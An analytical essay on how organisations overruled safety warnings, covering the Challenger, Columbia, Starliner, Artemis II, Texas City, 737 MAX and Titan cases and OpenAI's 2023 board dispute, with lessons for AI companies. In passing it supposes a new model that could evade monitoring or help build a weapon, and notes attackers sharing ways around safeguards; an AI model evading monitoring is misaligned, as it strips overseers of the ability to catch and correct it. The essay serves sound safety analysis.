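In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman compared estimates of how often NASA would lose a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers estimated roughly 1 flight in 100, and managers estimated 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

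The shuttle had flown safely 24 times. If q is the probability of losing it on any one flight, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − q)²⁴. The upper limit for q at 95% confidence is the value at which so long a run of luck would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)²⁴ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

The flight record alone was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to lower that limit to 1 in 100,000.

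The shuttle's first 24 flights, all without a loss, also did little to settle the dispute. Such a run had a 79% chance of happening on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on the managers'. An observer who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should therefore have raised the managers' chance of being right only from 50% to 56%. The loss of the 25th flight was a thousand times as likely on the engineers' estimate as on the managers'. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

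Feynman thought the managers had misused their tests and analysis. On one flight, a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in the laboratory, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". He compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the designers did not intend it to crack at all.

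A safe record with earlier AI models is even weaker evidence that a new one is safe. The calculation assumes that every trial carries the same risk. This was nearly true of Shuttle flights because the design changed little, but the assumption still failed on a morning much colder than the others. AI companies deliberately change the design so that new models can do things earlier ones couldn't. If 24 models were too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon, their harmless record is no evidence that the company's safeguards would hold for a 25th that could help. Even a billion harmless conversations are good evidence only about ordinary users, not about a rare, skilled attacker or a more capable model.

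### *Columbia* and the missing photographs

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had usable pictures, although the original specifications did not allow it. The shuttles had always returned, and managers had come to see the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers ordered a study but let two more shuttles, the second of which was *Columbia*, fly before it was due.

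Engineers saw the strike on film the day after the launch but could not tell how bad the damage was. Over the following days, staff tried three times to get military photographs of the wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, looked for someone with a formal requirement for the pictures, found no one, and ended the effort. The engineers assessing the damage had sent their request through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command.

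The engineers were then in much the same position as Thiokol's, because they had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the photographs they needed to show it. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it. The engineers then estimated the damage with software that NASA had tested only on far smaller pieces of debris. Their analysis reached the management team with its conclusion that the foam was no danger, but without most of the uncertainty.

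Production pressure partly explains the refusal to obtain photographs, since NASA was trying to finish the core of the space station by February 2004 and a serious foam problem would have grounded later flights. But taking photographs would have been less disruptive than postponing a launch, so the refusal makes more sense if managers already thought the foam was harmless. They also assumed they could do nothing about a damaged wing in orbit. Investigators later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

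A few days after the accident, shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore held up a piece of foam and discounted it as a likely cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Vaughan says that someone in his job might have said the same about O-ring erosion before 1986.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also concluded that NASA had repeated its earlier failure. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the board had asked Vaughan to join it. Its conclusion is therefore weaker confirmation of her theory than an independent finding would be. Documents that NASA wrote before the accident support the theory more strongly, since they show officials accepting one foam loss after another.

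### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule, carrying two astronauts on its first crewed test flight, lost its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the International Space Station. It regained control and docked. NASA later brought the capsule home without them, and they stayed on the station for months longer than planned.

In February 2026 NASA released a 311-page internal report on the flight of Boeing's Starliner, according to *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*. NASA blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in testing, "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns" in its announcement, which appears in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026). Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, Scientific American reported. The investigators criticised NASA's own leaders as well as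 the hardware, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Boeing said in a statement carried by NASASpaceflight (2026) that the report would reinforce improvements it was already making.

NASA gave the flight its most serious classification, the one it had used for *Challenger* and *Columbia*, although nobody was hurt. People in the near-miss experiments usually did not take lucky escapes that seriously. But NASA took about 20 months to do so, and Isaacman was judging decisions made before he became administrator, which is easier than judging his own.

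NASA also acted on a warning during the mission when it decided not to bring the crew home in Starliner. The capsule landed safely without them, but that does not make the decision wrong.

### Overruled warnings that end well

The managers who looked only at flights with damaged O-rings could not see the effect of temperature. People who study only disasters have the same problem, called selection on outcome. Investigators examine a launch because it ended badly, and they find a tight schedule, a waiver and an engineer who objected. These may be just as common before successful launches. Suppose 95% of launches take place under schedule pressure and the pressure has no effect on safety. Investigators of four disasters would have an 81% chance of finding schedule pressure in all four.

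Feynman partly corrected for this by examining the shuttle's main engines, which had worked properly on *Challenger*'s last flight. He found that standards had slipped there too. At first, NASA would certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice that long. For one set of turbine blades, it eventually set the limit at the running time at which inspectors had first found a crack. Yet the engines never destroyed a shuttle. An organisation can apparently lower its standards for years without a disaster, so evidence that an AI company has lowered its standards would not show that a disaster is likely soon.

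Artemis II, NASA's first crewed flight around the moon since 1972, is a recent example of a safe flight that followed an overruled warning. After an uncrewed test in 2022, engineers found more than 100 places where the Orion capsule's heat shield had worn away unexpectedly. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) listed this among several anomalies that "pose significant risks to the safety of the crew". NASA decided to keep the shield for the crewed flight and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

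AccuWeather reported that Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and NASA research scientist, spent months trying to change the minds of NASA's leaders. A critic in The New York Times' *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission* called the plan "reckless". Scientific American quoted another view, that NASA could make a different shield but doing so would have delayed the programme further. NASA launched the mission on 1 April 2026, and the crew returned safely on 10 April.

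Artemis II's safe return is only weak evidence that NASA judged the heat shield's risk correctly, though New Space Economy's *The Artemis II Heat Shield Controversy* describes the return as a vindication. If the critics had put the risk of losing the crew at 5% and NASA had put it at 0.5%, a safe return would be only about 1.05 times as likely under NASA's estimate as under the critics'. Measurements of the used shield are much better evidence because they can show how close it came to failing.

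If the capsule had burned up, investigators would have found unexpected damage on an earlier flight, an expert whose objections NASA rejected, and a replacement heat shield that would have caused a delay. *Challenger* and *Columbia* would have been obvious comparisons. However, Camarda's warning reached the top of the agency, and Isaacman, who had already accepted the decision to fly, arranged for him to question the heat-shield experts at a meeting of more than three hours. A good process can still produce a wrong decision, but in 1986 the people at NASA with final authority never had the chance to consider the objection to launching *Challenger*.

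Hardly any of this history concerns a charismatic leader. Mulloy and Ham had influence because of their jobs, and Thiokol's managers gave way to a customer. NASA's most senior officials had not heard of the dispute over the cold, so they could not have reassured anyone about it. The inquiries therefore support criticism of AI companies over pressure to keep going much better than they support criticism over loyalty. This may just be because NASA is a government agency whose administrators come and go, so its engineers never had to object to a founder.

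## Inquiries into industrial accidents and the Titan submersible

Three other disasters involved companies that were under commercial pressure or led by a dominant founder: the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and the 2023 loss of OceanGate's *Titan* submersible. As with the shuttle, investigators studied these cases because people died, so the cases can show how a warning failed but not how often similar warnings are false alarms.

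### Texas City and the injury rate

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at the Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate alarm did not sound. The liquid escaped through an old vent stack that opened into the air, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers BP had placed nearby, and injured about 180 people.

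The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, published its report on the explosion in 2007 and found many earlier warnings. Between 1994 and 2004 the same stack was involved in eight serious incidents, but none led managers to replace it. Operators had also let the liquid rise too high during most of the unit's start-ups since 2000, and no one treated these as near misses. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed more than 1,000 workers told the plant's managers that they had found an exceptional fear of catastrophe. That March, the refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

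BP's executives had ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs in 1999, and in 2004 they asked the refineries for another 25%. Maintenance spending did rise shortly before the accident, but the Board found that much of the money went to complying with environmental rules and fixing breakdowns. It concluded that cost-cutting, underinvestment and production pressure had damaged safety. A panel that BP set up at the Board's urging, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, was more cautious and said it lacked the evidence to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety work to cut costs. Both conclusions can be right, because executives can set a company-wide target without knowing which repairs a plant will postpone to meet it.

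The two inquiries agreed that BP had misread its injury statistics. Texas City recorded the lowest injury rate in its history in 2004, even though three workers died there that year. The rate mostly counted accidents such as falls and cuts, which have different causes from explosions. Making people wear gloves can prevent many cuts, but it doesn't repair a broken level gauge. If neglected refineries have low injury rates as often as well-maintained ones do, a low rate is no evidence of whether a refinery is neglected.

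An AI company could make the same mistake with its record on everyday harms. Its models might give fewer offensive replies and less bad medical advice each year, and users might complain less. Executives would be wrong to infer that a new model can't help someone build a weapon or wouldn't evade monitoring, because those dangers have other causes. The everyday record would be informative only where the same protections guard against both kinds of harm, for example if one monitoring system has to catch both minor and serious misuse.

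BP's executives had few useful figures on the risk of an explosion. AI companies have an advantage because their safety frameworks require them to test their models directly for some catastrophic abilities, but a framework covers only the dangers that somebody thought to list. A better routine statistic, for a refinery or an AI company, would be how often protections fail, such as when alarms don't work, someone has switched off monitoring, or safety repairs are overdue.

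BP's chief executive, John Browne, was widely admired for his leadership on climate change. The Baker panel thought the refineries would probably have been safer if he had shown a similar commitment to preventing accidents there. A respected leader can therefore affect safety through what they pay attention to, even if nobody is afraid to contradict them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, a modified version of its existing 737 that was faster and cheaper to develop than a new plane. Barkett and colleagues recount that the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and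 an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

In September 2020, the Democratic majority staff of the US House transportation committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, based largely on internal documents. It describes several warnings that came before the second crash:

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What happened next |
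|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | Boeing staff | Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds, as the regulator's guidance allowed |
| December 2015 | An engineer asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing colleagues | Boeing kept the single sensor |
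| June 2018 | Ed Pierson, a factory manager, wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane, and asked for a halt to production | The head of the 737 programme | Production continued |
| December 2018 | After the first crash, an official analysis predicted about 15 more over the fleet's lifetime without a fix | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software |

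Pierson's warning shows why investigators should check what a warning was about. He worried that exhausted workers were making mistakes in the factory, but accident investigators mainly blamed the design of MCAS and the assumptions about pilots. The crashes therefore don't by themselves prove him right, although he maintains that production problems contributed.

The commercial pressure is unusually well documented. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. An engineer who described MCAS as new and potentially dangerous would have made that training more likely. Managers also kept a countdown clock in a conference room.

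The committee was especially critical of delegated certification, in which Boeing employees checked the company's work on the FAA's behalf. Several of these employees knew about the ten-second simulator result and did not report it to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Barkett and colleagues add that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers, so the regulator could still disregard a warning that got past the company.

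Delegation itself may not be the main fault. A special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA had followed its procedures when it certified the plane. But a regulator can follow its procedures and still lack a crucial test result, and delegation made the FAA depend on Boeing's employees to volunteer it.

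The decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash was less clearly reckless than it looks. The estimate of 15 crashes among 4,800 planes, each flying for 30 years, amounts to one per 9,600 plane-years. At that rate, with roughly 350 planes in service, the chance of another crash within six months was about 2%, and the FAA had also reminded pilots how to respond. But the MAX had flown for fewer than 300 plane-years before the Lion Air accident, so at the estimated rate, the chance of a crash by then was at most 3%. That should have cast doubt on the estimate, which assumed that about 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly.

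### How general the pattern is

Texas City is a good example of the normalization of deviance, because operators and managers tolerated high liquid levels and vapour releases for years. The 737 MAX is a less clear example. Boeing did expand MCAS in steps, each of which it judged acceptable, but in December 2018 the FAA made a conscious decision about a risk it had just calculated.

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), the review that Barkett and colleagues cite, covers 33 studies. Four themes recurred in the studies' explanations: people came to see a risk as normal, production pressure encouraged shortcuts, the organisation's culture supported them, and nothing bad happened afterwards. The industries included oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, so the pattern isn't limited to NASA.

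The reviewers selected papers that already used the concept, so they could not estimate how often the pattern occurs. To estimate that, researchers would have to take a random sample of accepted anomalies from ordinary companies and track what happened to them. The review is also of little use for studying dominant leaders, for which the *Titan* is the better case.

### The *Titan*'s founder and his critics

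OceanGate was a small American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* for up to $250,000 each. Its submersible, the *Titan*, had a carbon-fibre hull, although deep-diving craft normally use steel or titanium. The *Titan* imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was the company's co-founder and chief executive.

Rush was also secretary of the board and the primary investor. According to the Coast Guard report, quoted by Divernet, these roles gave him "centralised and dominant control" over OceanGate's decisions. The first director of engineering told investigators that Rush "wouldn't hire anybody that disagreed with him", according to *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

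In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, sent Rush and other directors an inspection report on the first hull, describing visible porosity and layers of carbon fibre that had separated. Fortune (2024) reported that he later testified that "there was no way I was signing off on this". Rush recorded a meeting with Lochridge on 19 January and, according to Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, said there that "there has to be some confidence in senior management". OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days later.

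Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. OceanGate then sued him, partly for breaching a confidentiality agreement, and he dropped the complaint. The officials investigators asked could not recall any contact between the regulator and the Coast Guard about the case. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls this a missed opportunity for early government intervention.

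Outside experts objected too. In March 2018, dozens of people from the submersible industry signed a letter warning Rush that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could have catastrophic results and urging him to have the *Titan* independently certified. Their professional body never formally sent it, but Rush saw a copy and discussed it with William Kohnen, who had led the effort. That month Rob McCallum, an expedition organiser, made similar criticisms by email. Rush replied that he had far too often heard "baseless cries" that he would kill someone, and that he took them as a serious personal insult.

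OceanGate responded publicly in a 2019 blog post, which argued that educating outsiders about every innovation before real-world testing was "an anathema to rapid innovation", according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (June 2026). OceanGate had a reasonable point, since certifiers had no established standard for carbon-fibre hulls and approval could take years. But the lack of a standard was also a reason to do more testing.

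These early warnings concerned a hull that never went to the *Titanic*. In April 2019 Karl Stanley, a submersible operator, heard cracking on a test dive and warned Rush about it in writing. Later that year OceanGate found that the hull was damaged and took it out of service. The company acted once the damage was plain enough, but it then built another hull from the same material.

### Earlier dives and abnormal readings

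According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, normal practice would have been to put full-scale hulls through hundreds or possibly thousands of pressure cycles. OceanGate tested the second hull four times. Two one-third-scale models had failed at pressures equivalent to depths of 3,000 and 3,300 metres, short of the *Titanic*'s depth of about 3,800 metres. OceanGate and its contractor judged that the models were unrepresentative because their carbon fibre was unusually wavy. They may have been right, but OceanGate then changed its manufacturing method and did not test a model made the new way.

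OceanGate relied on sensors in the hull to warn of failure. Some detected the sound of breaking fibres, and others measured strain, or how much the hull deformed under pressure. The acoustic system had yellow and red warning levels, but the company had never tested a full-scale hull to destruction, so it could not know how much noise would come before a failure, or how early. According to The Jerusalem Post, OceanGate never aborted a dive because of a monitoring alert.

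On 15 July 2022, people inside the *Titan* heard a loud bang as it surfaced from its 80th dive. Staff and passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the sensor data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The *Titan* returned to the wreck four days later.

The strain readings had changed by then. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated after dive 80 and that OceanGate should have retired it immediately. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada agrees that the readings may have indicated damage, but says that nobody can determine whether the bang caused it, because OceanGate did not inspect the hull thoroughly. A thorough inspection would have required time and money to take the submersible apart.

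The next dives were successful, but they were not good evidence that the hull was sound. The earlier calculation assumed that every shuttle flight carried the same risk, whereas a structure that wears out becomes more likely to fail with use. Suppose engineers know only that a hull will fail on one of its 11th to 20th dives, each equally likely. The risk on the first dive is zero, but after 13 safe dives only seven possibilities are left, so the risk on the next one is about 14%. The *Titan* had reached the wreck 13 times before its final descent. AI models don't wear out like this, although a safeguard can weaken with use if attackers share ways of getting around it.

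OceanGate was also short of money. It asked employees to defer their pay in 2022 and 2023, and left the *Titan* outdoors through much of a Canadian winter because it could not afford to transport the submersible home. It gave customers credit instead of refunds for cancelled dives, so those customers were still waiting for places on a dive. None of its four earlier missions in 2023 had reached the *Titanic*, and its charter of the support ship would end a week after the fatal dive. The U.S. Coast Guard found that senior leaders had let financial shortfalls and customers' expectations override the person in charge of each dive.

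### Fear, loyalty or groupthink

The official reports explain OceanGate's decisions differently. The NTSB gives inadequate engineering as the probable cause, with weak regulation and flawed analysis of the sensor data as contributing factors. The Coast Guard's list of primary causes also includes the use of firings and threats to discourage people from raising safety concerns. The Canadian investigators say that power dynamics hindered risk management, and that groupthink and confirmation bias were probably involved.

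There is better evidence of fear at OceanGate than of groupthink. Lochridge and others stated their objections openly, and OceanGate fired some of them. The director of finance and human resources left at the same time as Lochridge because of safety concerns, a director of engineering lost his job in 2021 after disagreements with Rush, and another employee left in 2022 after raising concerns. These people did not censor themselves to preserve harmony, and they do not seem to have been captivated by Rush.

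Groupthink or loyalty may better describe those who stayed. Employees on the final expedition told investigators that safety was a priority, and one said that Rush "preached" it. They identified the small boats that ferried people to the launch platform as the biggest hazard. This resembles BP's mistake, because OceanGate held frequent meetings about injuries while nobody knew how long the hull would last. On the day of the accident, the dive scored 35 on the company's risk form, below the 48 that would have counted against diving. The form's maintenance questions covered recent major work, unfinished repairs and changes of configuration, so a hull that nobody had inspected could pass all three.

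The departures may explain this confidence better than persuasion does. By 2023 OceanGate had 15 employees and no director of engineering, and the last person in that job had a background in software and electronics. The Canadian investigators thought the remaining staff probably didn't know enough to see how dangerous it was to work without experts. An observer at a meeting that year could have seen an open, friendly discussion with no serious objections.

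Rush's presence on board is strong evidence that he believed the *Titan* was safe enough. When he chose to continue diving, he was risking his own life as well as his passengers'. Stock options and earnings targets can encourage executives to gamble with other people's safety, but removing such incentives would not have corrected Rush's estimate of the risk.

### OceanGate and the AI companies

OceanGate resembles some AI companies in important ways. A founder with a mission led it, it worked on a new technology, and it believed that outside approval would slow innovation. It also chose its own tests and decided for itself what the results meant. But the differences are large:

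| | OceanGate in 2023 | The leading AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 15 employees | Thousands at the largest |
| Technical staff | Few engineers left and no head of engineering | Many specialists, some of whom work only on safety |
| Oversight | No registration, certification or inspection | Legal duties in California and the European Union, though companies still make most release decisions |
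| Safety standards | Established ones for submersibles, which OceanGate did not follow | Few settled standards for dangerous abilities |
| People at risk | Those on board, including the founder | Mostly outsiders, potentially very many |

The first three differences should make it harder for one person to suppress a warning at an AI company. Thousands of employees can't all depend on one person's approval the way OceanGate's staff did, and an engineer who resigns from a large company leaves behind colleagues who understand the same problem. The other two differences make AI companies more worrying. Rush's critics could name the standards he was ignoring and the tests he should have run, while an AI researcher who objects to a release may have to argue about what counts as adequate evidence.

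Even in a company with thousands of engineers, only a small team may understand a particular evaluation well enough to notice that its results are alarming. If those people leave, or managers replace them with people who always agree, the company could be about as unaware of that danger as OceanGate was of the state of its hull.

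## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's directors had the power to remove Sam Altman, whereas nobody at OceanGate could remove Stockton Rush. They dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but four days later they agreed to take him back after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Testimony and reporting since then give little support to the impression that the dismissal was a safety warning or that employees rejected it out of loyalty.

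### From the memo to the letter

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, worked elsewhere and held no shares in OpenAI.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. The testimony, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, was for Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Sutskever had waited until enough directors had left that most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He then took his concerns to the three outside directors. When they asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo in a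 disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever also took her word for events he had not witnessed. He named people who could confirm those events, but testified that it had not occurred to him to speak to several of them. He also did not recall the directors discussing whether to speak to them.

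When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he then resigned.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Sutskever testified that executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks ended almost immediately.

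On Sunday 19 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them. That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Sutskever also signed the letter. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote in a post that PYMNTS quotes.

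The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) reports that he formally returned on 29 November with a new three-member board. Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

### Testimony, documents and anonymous accounts

Several people have now given sworn testimony supporting the directors' complaint about Altman's honesty. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner described a "pattern of behavior", rather than a single cause, involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported.

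Altman rejected these descriptions under oath, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In March 2024 he had apologised for one dispute with a former director, saying he could have handled it "with more grace and care" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*).

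These witnesses are less independent than they look. Much of what Sutskever told the directors came from Murati, so his account and hers shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision. Sutskever and Murati have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI, which gives them a possible reason to damage a competitor. But Sutskever had much more to lose than to gain by calling OpenAI's chief executive a liar, because he owned about $7 billion of the company in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and believed it was probably paying his legal fees.

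In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. *OpenAI #16*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes it extensively. Farrow and Marantz drew on Sutskever's material and on notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 to co-found Anthropic. Both collections recorded many alleged deceptions by Altman that might each seem minor, such as offering two people the same job, and Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither contained a "smoking gun".

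One of the more serious allegations concerns Microsoft's investment. OpenAI's charter provided that it might one day stop competing with another company and help it instead, and Amodei had made protecting that clause his main safety demand. As the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block mergers. According to the article, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm this to Altman. Altman told the reporters that he did not remember this. Amodei now runs a competitor, which may bias his account, but the wording of a contract is easier to check than a recollection of somebody's tone.

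Other striking claims in the article come from anonymous sources. A board member called Altman "unconstrained by truth", and people on a call after the dismissal said he told the directors, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying it. The journalist Karen Hao also relied heavily on interviews for her book *Empire of AI*. She was one of the few reporters to gain access to OpenAI and spoke to its leaders and scientists, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. People often tell a journalist things they would not say in public, but they don't face cross-examination, which in Sutskever's case exposed how little of his memo he had checked himself.

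### Why 747 people signed

There are at least four plausible reasons for signing the letter, and each predicts something different:

| Main reason for signing | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Devotion to Altman | Staff would follow him to Microsoft even at a loss, and would believe him over the board whatever it told them |
| The pending share sale | People with more shares would sign more readily, whatever they thought of Altman, and would accept another chief executive who saved the sale |
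| Fear that OpenAI would collapse | Altman's critics would sign too, and the letter would stress damage to the company |
| Pressure from colleagues | People with private doubts would sign, mostly after many others had |

Devotion to Altman has the weakest support as a general explanation for the employees' threat to join Microsoft. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* reports that unnamed employees told Business Insider the threat was a bluff and hardly anyone wanted to work there. One said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. These are a few anonymous people, and others may well have adored him. An unnamed technology executive told The New Yorker that Altman was "unbelievably persuasive", but being persuasive in private conversations does not mean that 747 people were devoted to him.

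The share sale gave employees a strong incentive to sign the letter. Thrive Capital and possibly other investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) judged it "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. Sohail puts a typical equity package at $2 million over four years, on top of a base salary of at least $300,000. Microsoft had promised to match employees' pay, but only verbally. The obvious way to test this explanation would be to break down the signatures by shareholding, but no such breakdown is public.

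The best evidence that people signed the letter because they feared the company would collapse is that Sutskever and Murati were among them. Sutskever had spent a year thinking about how to remove Altman, and testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. He also testified that he wasn't worried about losing his shares, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they had been worth. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, and AIChief's *Mira Murati’s deposition* reports that she was the first to sign. Neither fits the description of a devoted follower. The text of the letter also supports this explanation. The signatories complained that the way the directors had dismissed Altman had "undermined our mission and company", and that replacing Murati was against the company's interests.

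It is hard to separate ordinary employees' fear that OpenAI would collapse from their interest in the share sale, because a collapse would also have made their shares worthless. An employee who cared only about money therefore had the same reason to sign the letter as one who cared only about the mission.

Pressure from colleagues probably increased the number of signatures. Some employees told Business Insider that they felt pushed to sign, and people familiar with the events told the Financial Times that staff had pressed Sutskever to change sides. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, who admitted having no data, pointed out that if Altman returned, anyone who hadn't signed would be on a short public list of people who disliked the boss. The count rose from more than 500 to 747 within a day, though it would have risen anyway as people woke up and read the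 letter.

The final number of signatures is poor evidence of what staff wanted, as a simple model shows. Suppose 40% of staff would sign regardless of what others did, another 30% would sign once a third of their colleagues had, and 27% would sign once two thirds had. The first group is large enough to bring in the second, and together they bring in the third, so 97% sign. If only 30% had been willing to sign on their own, nobody else would have joined them. A moderate difference in private opinion can therefore determine whether a petition fails or nearly everyone signs it.

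The directors' silence made all four reasons stronger. Research on charisma suggests that followers give a leader the benefit of the doubt when the facts are unclear, and the directors explained very little. Employees could see that the company might fall apart, but not what they would gain by accepting that risk. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". The directors may have said so little because much of their evidence came from Murati, and publishing it would have exposed her while she was running the company. The letter is therefore poor evidence that staff discounted a warning out of loyalty, because the board had never shown them one.

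### Whether it was a safety warning

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the earlier board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It found that the board's original statement was accurate and that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

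A board can have good reason to dismiss someone it isn't obliged to dismiss, so that finding doesn't establish that the directors were wrong. The new board's members had taken their seats as part of Altman's return, though Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review. The board never published a full report, and current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that the lack of disclosure shocked them. Altman said he believed that directors who joined later had all received oral briefings on the findings, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie".

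The directors' complaints included disputes about safety. The clearest example was in India, where, according to The New Yorker, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard about it only when an employee pulled her aside. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said the breach was "completely ignored". Toner has also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

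The evidence about another model, GPT-4 Turbo, is weaker. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, had said about sending the model to the safety board that reviewed releases. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Their paid expert, the former law dean David Schizer, assumed this account was true when he testified that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had wanted it to be. He had believed Murati and never asked Kwon.

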